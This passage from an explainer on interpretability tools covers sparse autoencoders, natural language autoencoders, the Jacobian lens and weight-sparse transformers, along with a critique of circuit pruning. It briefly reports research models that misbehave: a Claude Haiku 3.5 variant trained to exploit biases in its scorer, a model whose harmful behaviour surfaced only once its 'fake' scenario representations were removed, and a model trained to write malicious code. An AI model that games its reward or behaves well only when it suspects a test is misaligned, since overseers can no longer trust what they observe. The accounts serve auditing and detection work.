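Another possibility is that a feature is anything that would get its own neuron in a network with enough neurons. Dictionaries can roughly test this, because a researcher can give them as many entries as they like. So far, larger dictionaries have kept producing new and more specific entries instead of settling on a final list. However, the sparsity penalty favours entries for combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square", or use one of nine combined entries, which incurs a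 smaller penalty. The original network did not have that penalty, so with more neurons it might have represented these things differently.

Some researchers call any function of the input a feature. Olah finds this definition unsatisfactory because a mixture of "car" and "cat" would then be as much a feature as "car" is. The definition would also mean that there was no correct list of features to look for.

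Leask and colleagues show that sparse autoencoders don't reliably find a unique, complete and indivisible set of features, but they are unsure whether such a set exists. A debugger doesn't need indivisible units. A C program can store a date as one variable with fields for the day, month and year, and GDB can print the whole date or any field. This causes no confusion because the debug information records which fields belong to which variable. Someone using several dictionaries has no such record of how the entries in one relate to those in another.

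### Simpler methods and larger collections

Dictionaries have also performed worse than simpler tools in some tests. In the experiments on first letters, no dictionary entry performed as well as a linear probe trained on labelled examples. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford's NLP group, found that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. The experiments on subject-verb agreement showed that neurons are a serious alternative to dictionary entries for tracing circuits.

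Unlike a probe, a dictionary can reveal a property that the researcher did not think to look for. Sometimes a dictionary entry is also very accurate. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that identified grammatical sentences better than a benchmark's official labels did. More often, no small set of entries captures the concept someone needs. For example, dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have them.

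Newer designs fix some of the faults. Transcoders learn to predict later activations instead of rebuilding the current ones, and crosscoders can cover several layers at once. Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries more stable by pooling distinct entries from several training runs, without losing reconstruction accuracy. Absorption has been more persistent: Chanin and colleagues found it in three designs.

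Despite these faults, dictionaries are now easy to search. Neuronpedia, created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, offers search over more than 50 million dictionary entries and other vectors. Users can search the labels by meaning, or run text through a model and see which entries activate. The platform added plain neurons in November 2026. Unlike dictionary entries, these don't depend on how somebody trained a second network, which is a practical advantage.

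### Translating an activation into a paragraph

Anthropic researchers have tried to remove the need for a fixed dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a passage of text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

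L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

The researchers report the share of variation that the text preserves,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was still missing.

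This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, and without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to in each passage.

One of several checks used a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the change succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the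 edited version did not change the model's behaviour.

The method also helped researchers find the cause of a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the readouts long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led them to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

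In a more controlled test, AI agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with natural language readouts could identify this motive without seeing the training data. Dictionaries did not reliably help. They had an entry for chocolate in recipes, but none for the broader idea of exploiting a biased scoring system. The readouts did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agents found, so they mainly helped by connecting the behaviours to a common cause.

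### A fluent account can be false

A false paragraph about a single activation is harder to catch than a wrong dictionary label, which is usually short and which a researcher can compare with many examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with about 24% of claims about specific details.

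Anyone can detect those errors by reading the original passage, but there is no such check for claims about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur at several tokens and confirming them by other means. Recurring claims are more likely to be true, at least when they concern the text.

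Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a text readout is true. In a separate experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers prepared one natural language autoencoder with ordinary summaries and another with deliberately false ones. After training, they reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, respectively. Claude judged only 7.6% of the first system's claims and 0.7% of the second's to be plausible. Both systems tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The reconstructor could also have learned to decode systematic falsehoods. Anthropic's readouts for larger models are far more accurate, but the experiment shows that low reconstruction loss alone does not explain their accuracy.

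In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) replaced the verbalizer's input activations with dictionary directions. It sometimes wrote reasonable labels for these directions, though Lin and Chanin had no explanation for why this worked. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Words that a model is ready to use

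The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words instead of a paragraph, and it needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation would affect what the model goes on to write. For layer ℓ, they compute the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they apply this matrix and then the model's own output steps:

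lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the last normalisation step, W_U is the output matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write. The method therefore relies on the vocabulary's designed meanings.

An activation can affect the output for reasons specific to one sentence, so the researchers averaged over many prompts to find concepts that the model could express in many situations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

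Gurnee and colleagues tested these readings by changing the activations. When they suppressed the directions that the lens identifies, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In a safety test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code. The interventions are stronger evidence than the word lists alone because they show that the model uses the directions.

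The list can still mislead. Each direction corresponds to one token, so a concept that takes several tokens to express may not appear. A top-ranked "bug" could refer to software or an insect. If an activation makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the effects can cancel in the average, which keeps the word off the list even if it matters on the current prompt. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced an improved version of the lens in October 2026.

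### Training a network to have fewer connections

All of these methods start with a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead make small transformers sparse during training. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream.

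The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing every other part's activation with its average. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. A programmer could easily give variable names to two of its neurons. One, in the first layer, detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

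Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The full model did make this mistake. This is close to ordinary debugging, because the researchers found a fault by reading the mechanism and then confirmed it by running the model.

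Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to match the leading models. At a given size, making a model sparser reduces its ability, and the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations, in the hope of explaining the ordinary models, but those results are preliminary.

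### Circuits that looked right but weren't

The small circuits are useful for debugging only if the full network works the same way. In February 2026, a researcher who had replicated the main results argued that it often does not. In the replication, which used short English sentences, sparse models did usually have smaller circuits. The problem was the pruning, the search that removes everything outside the circuit.

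A circuit's success at a task is evidently not enough to show that the network uses it, because pruning could find a circuit even for a task the model had never learned. The researcher pruned the model to predict "is" after sentences about men and "when" after sentences about women, where it would normally predict "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 parts did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 parts, so the larger size gave some indication that something was wrong.

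Some parts also changed meaning between the circuit and the full model. One unit had negative values for women's names in its circuit but positive values for men's names in the full model. A label based on the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on that shortcut.

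The criticism does not apply equally to every result in the original paper. The replication set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. Gao and colleagues had also confirmed the bracket fault in the full model, the kind of test that the misleading pronoun circuits failed. The replication concerns how people extract circuits, so it leaves open whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand.

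In the discussion that followed, another researcher reported seeing similar problems elsewhere and suggested a stricter test that removes random subsets of parts, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. If the test removes a fixed set, the search can choose parts whose effects happen to cancel, and varying the set would make this harder. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 still describes the original validation as having "considerable rigor".

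### The methods against the five guarantees

Dictionaries and sparse training come closest to giving a value a name and an address. Natural language readouts are the easiest to read, but they don't show which part of the activation a statement came from. The last column is the same for every method, because each one describes what a network does, including its mistakes.

| Method | One meaning at a time | Separate storage | Known location | Known place in the order | Intended value |
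|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Often, but absorption leaves gaps | No, directions overlap | A recorded direction, which may differ in another dictionary | Yes, a chosen layer | None |
| Natural language autoencoder | No, one passage covers many things and may be false | No | The layer and token only | Yes, a chosen layer | None |
| Jacobian lens | One token per direction, though a token can have several senses | No, directions overlap | A recorded direction for each token | Yes, but early layers are mostly unreadable | None |
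| Weight-sparse transformer | For some neurons | Partly, each neuron has few connections | Yes, though pruning may pick the wrong parts | Yes, layer by layer | None |
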